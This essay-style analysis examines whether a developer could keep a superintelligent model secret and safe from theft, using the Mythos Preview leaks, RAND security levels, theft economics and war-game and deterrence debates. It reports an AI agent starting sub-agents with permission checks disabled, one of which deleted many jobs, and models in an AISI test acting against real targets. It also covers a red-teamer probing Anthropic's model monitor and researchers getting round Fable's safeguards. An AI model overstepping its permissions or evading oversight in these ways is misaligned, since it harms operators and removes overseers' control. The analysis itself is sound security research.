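The public first heard of Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. The company's publishing software made every upload public unless the user changed a setting. Among the files, two security researchers found a draft announcement that described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had ever developed and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model. Within days it had also accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026).

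The official announcement followed on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations would use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

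A week later it released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Fable's automatic filters also screened for customers trying to copy its abilities into rival systems and sent their questions to a weaker model.

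On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Unauthorised use, but no known theft of the weights

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. According to The Next Web, they belonged to a Discord channel that gathers intelligence on unreleased AI models, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The group seems to have had access to the model before the US government's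 cybersecurity agency did (Tech Brew, 2026).

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, 2026).

These people could query a model running on computers they did not control, and Anthropic could stop them by cutting off their access. Someone who had copied the weights could have run the model anywhere, trained away its safeguards and sold copies, and Anthropic could not have taken it back. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of Mythos Preview's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that criticises Anthropic's "cybersecurity blunders", lists the leaked draft, the source code and the Discord group, but no stolen weights. In December, Mehta still described such a theft as a danger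 rather than an event in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

The intrusion was a successful theft attempt in the broad sense, although the group's members do not appear to have been working for a rival. If hobbyists could get in on the first day, an intelligence service probably could have too, and it would have kept its access secret instead of demonstrating it to Bloomberg as the hobbyists did.

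A rival with the same access could have tried to distil the model, although not easily on a large scale. Anthropic's price for partners was $125 per million tokens of output. Collecting 20 billion tokens, about as many example answers as the open model Olmo 3 used, would have cost

20,000 × $125 = $2.5 million

A rival could afford that, but somebody would probably have noticed that much spending on a contractor's account. The rival could have learned a good deal about what the model could do by asking it a few thousand well-chosen questions, which would have cost very little.

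### Signs of what a model can do

A developer of a secret ASI would not announce it, so rivals would have to learn of it in some other way. The leaked draft revealed most of what they would want to know: the model's name, that its training was complete, that it was expensive to run and that it was unusually good at hacking. It did not reveal how Anthropic had made the model. Nobody had to break in to get the draft, and the mistake that exposed it did not involve the systems that guard the weights. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still reveal that the model exists through a mistake by its marketing department.

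Published results can also reveal an unreleased model. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, based on results that an internal Claude model had found. A rival learns the model's minimum capability from such results, but not how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much computing power each success took.

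The developer of a secret ASI could publish nothing, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography. The developer would lose the credit and some of its appeal to investors and researchers. But even unpublished results can become known if they matter to other people's security. According to Mehta, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards that banks and governments rely on. Officials can hardly urge everyone to replace their encryption without suggesting that somebody may be able to break it.

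Ordinary use of an ASI would also leave traces. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within about two months. If a developer secretly used an ASI to repair software on that scale, other engineers would notice the many fixes and wonder who was finding the flaws. A run of new drugs or improbably good trades would draw similar attention. The developer could avoid these signs by leaving the ASI idle, but it would then gain little from having it.

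Staff are a less certain source of information. When researchers stop publishing or suddenly change projects, outsiders may suspect that something important is under way, but they learn what it is only if somebody talks. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved people from several teams to double the number working on the model's safeguards. Those people and their former teammates would have known that a powerful model was coming. The people who knew about Mythos Preview also included early customers, partner organisations, their contractors and government testers.

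Some internal models leave fewer traces because the developer does not plan to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions models for automating AI research, versions with their safeguards removed, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Such models have no launch date, customers or draft announcements, so a leak like the one in March is less likely.

### Signs of a large project

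A developer's data centres, electricity use and chip orders show how much it is spending, but very little about what it has achieved. Satellites can photograph a data centre during construction. A large one needs a grid connection, which involves the power company and often public permits. Chip orders may give the earliest warning, because a developer has to place them long before it fills its data centres, and the suppliers also deal with its competitors.

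If a rival learns that a new site draws 140 megawatts, and estimates that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it can calculate that the site holds about 100,000 chips. But it cannot tell whether the chips are training one enormous model, training twenty small ones or answering customers' questions. All the leading developers are building large sites, so another would stand out only if its developer had no obvious commercial use for it. A state project that suddenly ordered 100,000 chips would attract much more attention.

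These signs are therefore most useful to a rival that also has evidence of capability. A huge data centre and no new product could mean that the developer is hiding something, or that its latest model disappointed.

### An advance that needs no new buildings

A developer might also reach ASI through a better training method and run it on the chips it already has. Satellite photographs, power bills and chip orders would show nothing unusual. If better methods keep halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, a developer with two years of unpublished progress could get as much from 100,000 chips as its rivals would get from

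100,000 × 2³ = 800,000

The rival in the example above would have counted the chips correctly but still underestimated the developer by a factor of eight. A single large discovery could make the error much larger.

Mythos Preview improved without a new announcement. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, received a later version in the spring of 2026. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two simulated attacks on company networks. The later version solved one of them, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Even someone who knew all about the original version would have had an outdated idea of what Mythos Preview could do.

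A rival's ignorance would protect a developer best if the advance were algorithmic, particularly if only a dozen people understood the method. The rival would then have almost no way to discover it early except by spying or hiring one of those people. But as Geoffrey Prime's case suggested, ignorance would not stop a rival that routinely spies on leading laboratories. Keeping the buildings secret would not help much either once the developer started to use the results.

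### The developer's own government

A government does not need to steal from a company it can give orders to. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

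The directive was an export control, a legal tool better known for restricting weapons and chips. Under American law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply even when a company's own software automatically passed its foreign employees' requests to the model.

The government had imposed the controls after Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older or competing models could find the same flaws. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to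 his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

This order cut off foreigners' access to the models but did not give the models to the government. On the day the controls ended, however, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It described this as part of nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, and it might have offered something similar anyway. Still, a company can't easily refuse a government that can shut down its best products in an evening.

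In terms of the earlier rule, a government that orders its own company to share an ASI has a p close to 1, and c and L close to zero. But it has to know that the ASI exists. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about unreleased American models than American leaders know. A developer that hid an ASI from its own government would also have to do without that government's help against foreign spies and its threats of retaliation.

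Compulsion can have unwanted side effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that American companies may now be reluctant to reveal their strongest models for fear of further intervention, which would leave more models hidden. An order that bars foreign researchers from their own laboratory's work also gives them a reason to take a job elsewhere, and they would take their tacit knowledge with them. Each official who learns about an ASI is also another person a foreign intelligence service can approach.

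### How soon rivals caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close. It had announced a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 by late May, so the underlying model appeared no more than about six weeks after Project Glasswing. In AISI's other simulated attack, a 32-step intrusion called "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The difference may be luck, because two equally good models with nine successes between them in ten attempts each would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. But only Mythos Preview had solved "Cooling Tower", so it was probably still ahead.

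| Model | Available | Time after 7 April | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By late May | About 6 weeks at most | Somewhat behind Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attacks |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | 9 weeks | Newer model, with its hacking abilities restricted |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | By late June | Under 12 weeks | Possibly equal to the leading American models in cybersecurity |
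| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July | 14 weeks | Ahead of Fable 5 in a coding ranking |

The evidence for GLM-5.2 is limited. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University cite only early research and say that the model "may be on par". But its Chinese developer published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can modify and run it. Ji and Lohn conclude that restricting access to models can only delay the threats. K3's result comes from a coding ranking, which doesn't test hacking, so it shows only that the general gap had become small.

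The gaps were a little longer than they look, because Anthropic had finished training Mythos before the leak in March, and some partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement. Even so, the rivals followed too quickly to have started work in response to the news. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before the draft leaked, and would presumably have released it at about the same time if Anthropic had said nothing.

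The short delay may also explain why there is no public sign that a rival tried to steal the weights. Suppose Mythos Preview was worth $2 billion a year to a rival. Stealing it would have gained the rival only about $230 million if it expected to match the model in six weeks, or about $460 million if it expected to take twelve. A spying operation that cost $1 billion would have lost money even if it was certain to succeed. Most rivals could also buy Fable 5 within nine weeks. Mythos Preview is therefore a weak test of whether withholding a product drives rivals to spy. There may also have been attempts that nobody noticed.

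A larger lead would take longer to disappear. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. If the developer's secret model could handle tasks k times as long as its rivals' best model could, and the rivals kept up that pace, they would reach the secret model's level after

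T = 4.7 × log₂(k) months

T is under five months for a model that is twice as good, about 16 months for one that is ten times as good, and about 31 months for one that is a hundred times as good. AISI based its estimate on a few models and a narrow set of tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, so the true times could be shorter. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would follow the same trend.

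T is also only the time until rivals match the original secret. The developer would have advanced by then, perhaps far if the ASI was doing its research, so rivals could match the old secret and still be falling behind. In that case, waiting would be a poor alternative to theft, unlike with Mythos Preview.

A developer would also struggle to know its own k, because it sees only what its rivals release. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese privately had very good models. A developer that underestimated its rivals might spend heavily to guard a secret that one of them already had.

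## What it would take to keep a state out: RAND's five security levels

People who debate how well AI developers guard their models usually use a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. A developer at level 5 could probably stop even the most important operations of the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, enough to keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. Reaching level 5 would slow a developer's research and might take years. A superintelligence could help guard itself, but probably not soon enough to prevent an early theft.

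### How RAND built the scale

For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways an attacker might get the weights, sorted into nine groups. Some, such as malicious code and stolen passwords, are common in ordinary cybercrime. Others involve break-ins, tampering with a supplier's equipment or recruiting an employee. RAND then divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and defined a security level to match each.

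| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
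| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Attackers in the top class can also use equipment and access their government has built up over decades, and techniques years ahead of anything public. Even the strongest states would run only a handful of such operations.

A developer has to block every route, while a thief needs only one. Suppose that each of the 38 routes had a 99% chance of holding against a determined attacker, independently of the others. The chance that all of them held would be

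0.99^38 ≈ 68%

so an attacker who tried them all would get in about a third of the time. If each route held 99.9% of the time, the attacker's chance would fall to about 4%. Excellent software security is therefore of limited use to a developer that neglects its suppliers or its staff.

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND included some routes because people had already used them, and others because experts thought them likely or vouched for cases they could not discuss publicly. To estimate which attackers could use each route, RAND averaged the experts' opinions and rounded the results, though the experts sometimes disagreed sharply.

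RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023 after Meta gave the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed a leak, which came from an employee of one of its customers. Neither leak required anyone to breach the developer's own defences. The International AI Safety Report apparently did not count these leaks when it found no confirmed theft of weights.

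In 2026 RAND extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways a developer's methods could leak and defined five levels of security for those methods. Participants in the study thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit careless staff and poor procedures. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, but the choices aren't completely independent, because stolen weights may reveal some of the methods behind them.

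### How the level affects the number of attempts

Better security makes each attempt less likely to succeed, so fewer attempts are worthwhile. Suppose ten potential thieves value a developer's weights at $5 billion, $10 billion and so on up to $50 billion. Each attempt costs $1 billion, there is no penalty, and each thief tries once if the expected gain is greater than the cost.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Thieves who try | Expected thefts |
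|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, the chance of success falls to a fifth, but the expected number of thefts falls to less than an eighth. These figures are invented, and real thieves would not know their chances so exactly.

Weak security also makes an attempt cheaper. Against a developer at level 3, a state might need only a standard $10 million operation. If the weights are worth $50 billion to the state, that operation is worth its cost when the chance of success is above 0.02%, compared with 2% for a $1 billion operation. Many more governments can afford $10 million, and so can many companies.

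Level 5 might discourage nearly everyone except a state that expected an ASI to bring a decisive advantage. If that state valued the weights at $500 billion, a $1 billion operation would be worth its cost at a 1 in 500 chance of success.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times published its account on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the account. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

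The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact rating. An outside assessor cannot see all of a company's defences, although it may also miss some weaknesses. But Anthropic does not claim it can stop a capable state. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that the company's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could yet defend against them.

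Until May 2025, Anthropic's security standard explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state. Since RAND's level 3 covers insider threats, a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of level 3. Anthropic nonetheless names level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

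The August report also disclosed an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that theft of this model would be extremely bad, and he criticised Anthropic for still treating theft by states as out of scope. A developer that completed a secret ASI under the same conditions would be relying mainly on states not trying to steal it.

### The price of level 5

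Rosen said that to improve protection, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta said these measures could slow the development of new models. For protecting methods at levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think companies may need government help with some of these measures.

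Researchers would have to wait for approval to run code, move data or discuss a problem with a colleague on another team. Government-style vetting would probably also shrink the hiring pool by excluding many foreign researchers and putting off others. Vetting can still miss spies, as it did with Geoffrey Prime, who passed four reviews while spying at GCHQ.

Isolation would also make it harder for outsiders to check the developer's work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, describes one such check. In early 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models and found several new weaknesses. An outside evaluator at a level 5 laboratory would probably need a security clearance and might not be allowed to publish the results. Few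 people would then be able to judge whether a secret ASI was safe, or to object to how the developer used it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that strict security was worth the slowdown it would cause. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in secure rooms under strict vetting. Otherwise, he thought, American laboratories would soon lose their most important methods to China. He accepted that a laboratory that slowed down by 10% might lose ground to its American competitors. But he thought the country would be far better off progressing at 90% of the pace and keeping the results as a national edge than having everything stolen.

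Some simple arithmetic shows when he would be right. Let s be the fraction by which security slows research, G the developer's lead in months, and r the reduction in the yearly chance of a theft that would wipe out the lead. Security costs 12s months of progress a year and saves rG months on average, so it is worthwhile when

rG > 12s

A developer two years ahead should accept security that slows its work by 10% if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points. A developer two months ahead would need a reduction of more than 60 points. Most AI companies have had short leads, so they have had little commercial reason to adopt level 5, even if a theft would be disastrous for everyone else. This supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that the government should require laboratories to do much more. A developer with a secret ASI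 and a long lead would have stronger reasons of its own to adopt level 5.

But Aschenbrenner's measures would be hard to hide. A company that suddenly moved its best researchers into guarded, shielded buildings would show its rivals that it had something worth stealing. In the earlier example, a secret ASI was worth $5 billion to a rival that barely suspected it existed and $50 billion to one that was sure. If the new precautions revealed the ASI, they would have to cut the thief's chance of success to a tenth of what it was just to offset the added temptation.

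### Whether there is time

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies could start on the measures for level 3 now, without reorganising much. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to its weights. This optimism has some support from cybersecurity experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who argue that established controls can largely contain the danger from AI hacking. But they were discussing AI hacking in general, which is easier to defend against than a state's top-priority operation.

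Secrecy makes the limit on outgoing data more effective. A company with millions of customers may send out terabytes of answers, and a thief could try to hide stolen weights among them. A developer with a secret ASI has only its own staff to serve. If 1,000 researchers read the ASI's answers for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, they need about 720 megabytes of text. A thief who used that whole allowance to send out 2 terabytes of weights would need

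2,000,000 / 720 ≈ 2,800 days

or more than seven years. The developer would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk, and a limit on data would not prevent a researcher from describing a training method to a friend.

The higher levels take much longer to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start planning buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks now if they may one day need those levels, even if the work will take years to finish. The task is also getting harder. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences, and it expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of copying their models, such as distillation. It is also renting computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others.

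Government help would not guarantee success. The US government has had decades to practise the vetting and isolation that AI companies are only beginning to consider. Yet in June 2026, CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reported that the model had needed only hours to find certain flaws in those systems.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. That might be long enough to tighten access rules or fix known flaws, but not to build an isolated data centre and vet everyone who works there. A company with several years and its government's support may be able to reach level 4. A company that expects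 ASI sooner, and has not already started work on level 5, will probably build ASI before its defences are ready.

### Superintelligence as its own guard

A developer might hope that its ASI would close the gap. An AI that is better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks should also be better at security. It could search the developer's software for flaws, rewrite the weak parts and watch the network continuously. This is plausible because Mythos Preview, which is much weaker than an ASI, has already found thousands of serious flaws. The ASI would also have an advantage over outside attackers, since the developer could give it the full source code and a great deal of computing power.

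But the weights are worth stealing before the guard can do any of this. A thief could take them on the day that training ends, or take a nearly finished version earlier. Even afterwards, the ASI would need time. It might find a flaw in an afternoon, but engineers would have to test the repair without breaking the system, and some flaws would be in chips and buildings that take months to replace. If the chance of theft were 5% a month and the work took six months, the total would be

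1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

Perfect security at the end of those six months could not recover a copy stolen earlier. The thief would also have an ASI, and could use it to look for weaknesses in the original developer's defences.

Attackers will have their own AI even if they steal nothing. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes how someone in a bug-hunting programme used one American company's model against another's product. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) finds that attackers who use AI can work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. RAND's estimates of what an operation requires may therefore already be out of date. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, a job that needed 100 people in 2024 would need 10, the number RAND assigned to a criminal gang.

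More than 100 signatories warned in August 2026 that little time remained to prepare for such attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026). An ASI would probably defeat attackers who used much weaker models, so this defence works best for a developer with a long lead. If a rival were only a few weeks behind, its AI might be nearly as capable as the defending ASI and would need to find only one flaw that the ASI had missed.

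Insiders are harder for an ASI to stop than hackers. It could watch everything employees did on the developer's computers, and might have noticed Linwei Ding copying Google's documents into a notes application. It would have more trouble catching someone who memorised a method and repeated it at home. Some people must have the authority to move the weights or change the ASI's instructions, and a spy could recruit or threaten one of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. To meet that standard, the ASI would have to be able to refuse its developer's orders.

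The developer would then have to trust the ASI, and today's models give some reason for caution. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that started other agents with their permission checks switched off, while working on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. An ASI that controlled access to its own weights could make theft much harder for people, but the developer would have to rely on it not to copy the weights itself.

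## War games and deterrence proposals: theft, and sabotage when theft fails

A rival that cannot copy an ASI can still try to stop the developer from finishing it. No government has yet faced that choice, so the evidence comes from war games, scenarios and strategic argument. Players of one long-running war game often stole AI secrets, and some who fell behind went to war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter any country from racing to ASI. Critics doubt that governments could judge each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work.

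### Theft and war in a tabletop game

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI. Usually four teams play, some as governments (such as the United States and China) and others as companies (such as Google or Baidu). In 2024 the game's developers published a paper based on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the players' most common moves.

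Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the companies in the game generally ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

It is unclear how much of this would happen outside a game. A player who orders a theft does not risk prison or a real war. Players also know from the start that they are in a race and that the winner may gain enormous power, whereas the governments that might have stolen public-key cryptography from GCHQ probably did not know it existed. The 43 games also share a design, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Even a theft attempt in every game would show only that theft is an obvious move for people who accept the designers' picture of a race.

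War games can show how decisions depend on beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Two governments with the same intelligence about a secret project could therefore react very differently.

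### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a more detailed scenario. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is several months ahead of a Chinese one, DeepCent. Chinese spies already pass on OpenBrain's methods, but its model weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on well-guarded servers. China's leaders think they can probably steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so they must decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

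They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has greatly sped up OpenBrain's research. The American government retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has already moved much of its computing power to a protected site, and the attacks do little damage. China has fewer chips, so the theft does not put it ahead. But it shortens OpenBrain's lead so much that the company's leaders are reluctant to slow down when they later find signs that a newer model is deceiving them.

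A rival that can steal only once may do better to wait for a more valuable model. Suppose the next model will be worth three times as much to the rival as the current one. If its chance of success is 30% now, it should wait as long as it expects at least a 10% chance later, leaving aside the benefit of having the first model sooner. A year without theft attempts therefore doesn't show that nobody intends to steal from the developer. The developer might also prompt an earlier theft if rivals learn that it is about to tighten its security.

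The theft in the scenario depends mainly on Beijing understanding what the model is worth, OpenBrain's security being only at about level 3 on RAND's scale, and China having enough chips to use the weights. The security assumption looks realistic, since the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The dates are more doubtful, because the group behind the scenario published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025 that put the full automation of coding several years later than the scenario did. But a later date would give both sides longer to prepare, so it does not clearly make a theft less likely.

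In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites *AI 2027* to illustrate how leaked weights can eliminate safety advantages. The story illustrates this well, but it is not evidence that such a theft will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues included the theft because they thought it plausible, and anyone who treats the story as a forecast is relying on their judgement.

### The theft-or-attack dilemma

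Rivals might have a reason to attack a project precisely because they could not steal from it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race to ASI usually make. One is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous:

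1. An ASI gives a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermines that power's ability to retaliate. It also has to improve so quickly that rivals cannot keep up.
2. China would therefore see an American ASI project as a threat to its survival.
3. If China can steal the research or the weights, it may keep pace, and the United States does not get the advantage it was racing for.
4. If China cannot steal them, it may attack the project before the Americans finish.

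China would risk nuclear war by attacking, but Katzke and Futerman think it might judge that a limited attack would not lead to one, because the Americans would also want to avoid it. Such an attack could involve hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. It would have to come early, because a country that already had a decisive advantage would have little to fear.

Security measures look less attractive if blocking theft leads rivals to attack. A developer that reached RAND's security level 5 would be much harder to steal from, so a rival that had hoped to steal might consider a missile strike instead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

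Espionage can partly work, so the choice between theft and sabotage is less stark than they make it sound. A rival might steal training methods but not the weights, or get the weights and still be behind for lack of chips, as China is in *AI 2027*. It would also rarely know beforehand whether a theft was possible, so it would probably try for a while and consider an attack only when time seemed to be running out. A cautious government might do neither if it thought even a limited attack could lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite *Intelligence Rising* as evidence that countries that fall behind would attack, but the game's players risked nothing by doing so.

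Their conclusion also depends heavily on assuming that the advantage would be decisive. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A rival that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country whose AIs could do AI research without human help might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Past performance gaps cannot settle this, because people still directed the research behind those models.

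### Three ways to race safely

Katzke and Futerman name three conditions, any one of which might let a country race to ASI without a serious risk of war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not realised what ASI could do. But then they are not racing either, and the main argument for racing disappears.
- It can mislead its rivals about how far it has got.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. They would then be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for making its ASI safe.

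Secrecy is the only one of these that a developer could bring about on its own without giving up its lead. Katzke and Futerman think it is unlikely to work, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. They are probably right about a huge new project. But as the case of Mythos Preview suggested, these signs are better evidence of how much a developer is spending than of what it has achieved. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that an ASI project would be harder to detect if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power it needed or developers could spread the training over many sites.

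A developer that made a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might therefore keep it secret for some time. But a rival may act on suspicion alone. Suppose China believed there was a 20% chance that an American laboratory was months away from ASI, and a 90% chance that an American ASI would cost China its independence. It would then put its chance of losing its independence at 18%, high enough that a government might take considerable risks to reduce it. Secrecy could even make matters worse if the laboratory had not made a breakthrough, because the laboratory would have no convincing way to show this.

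### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They predict that powerful countries would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to ASI, because those countries could not trust whoever controlled it. They also propose that the countries make this threat clear in advance, so that nobody goes ahead with such a project.

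MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. But Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM works by pre-emption instead of retaliation, and they compare it with American action to stop Iran's nuclear development. They hope it will be needed for only some years, until countries can check on each other more reliably.

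A country would increase the pressure on the developer in steps, beginning with espionage to find out how far the project had got. It might then have hackers or a recruited employee secretly sabotage a training run. If the developer carried on, the country could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS review of the debate, lists physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure needed for training as the last step. The milder steps would partly serve as warnings, and the developer could stop after any of them.

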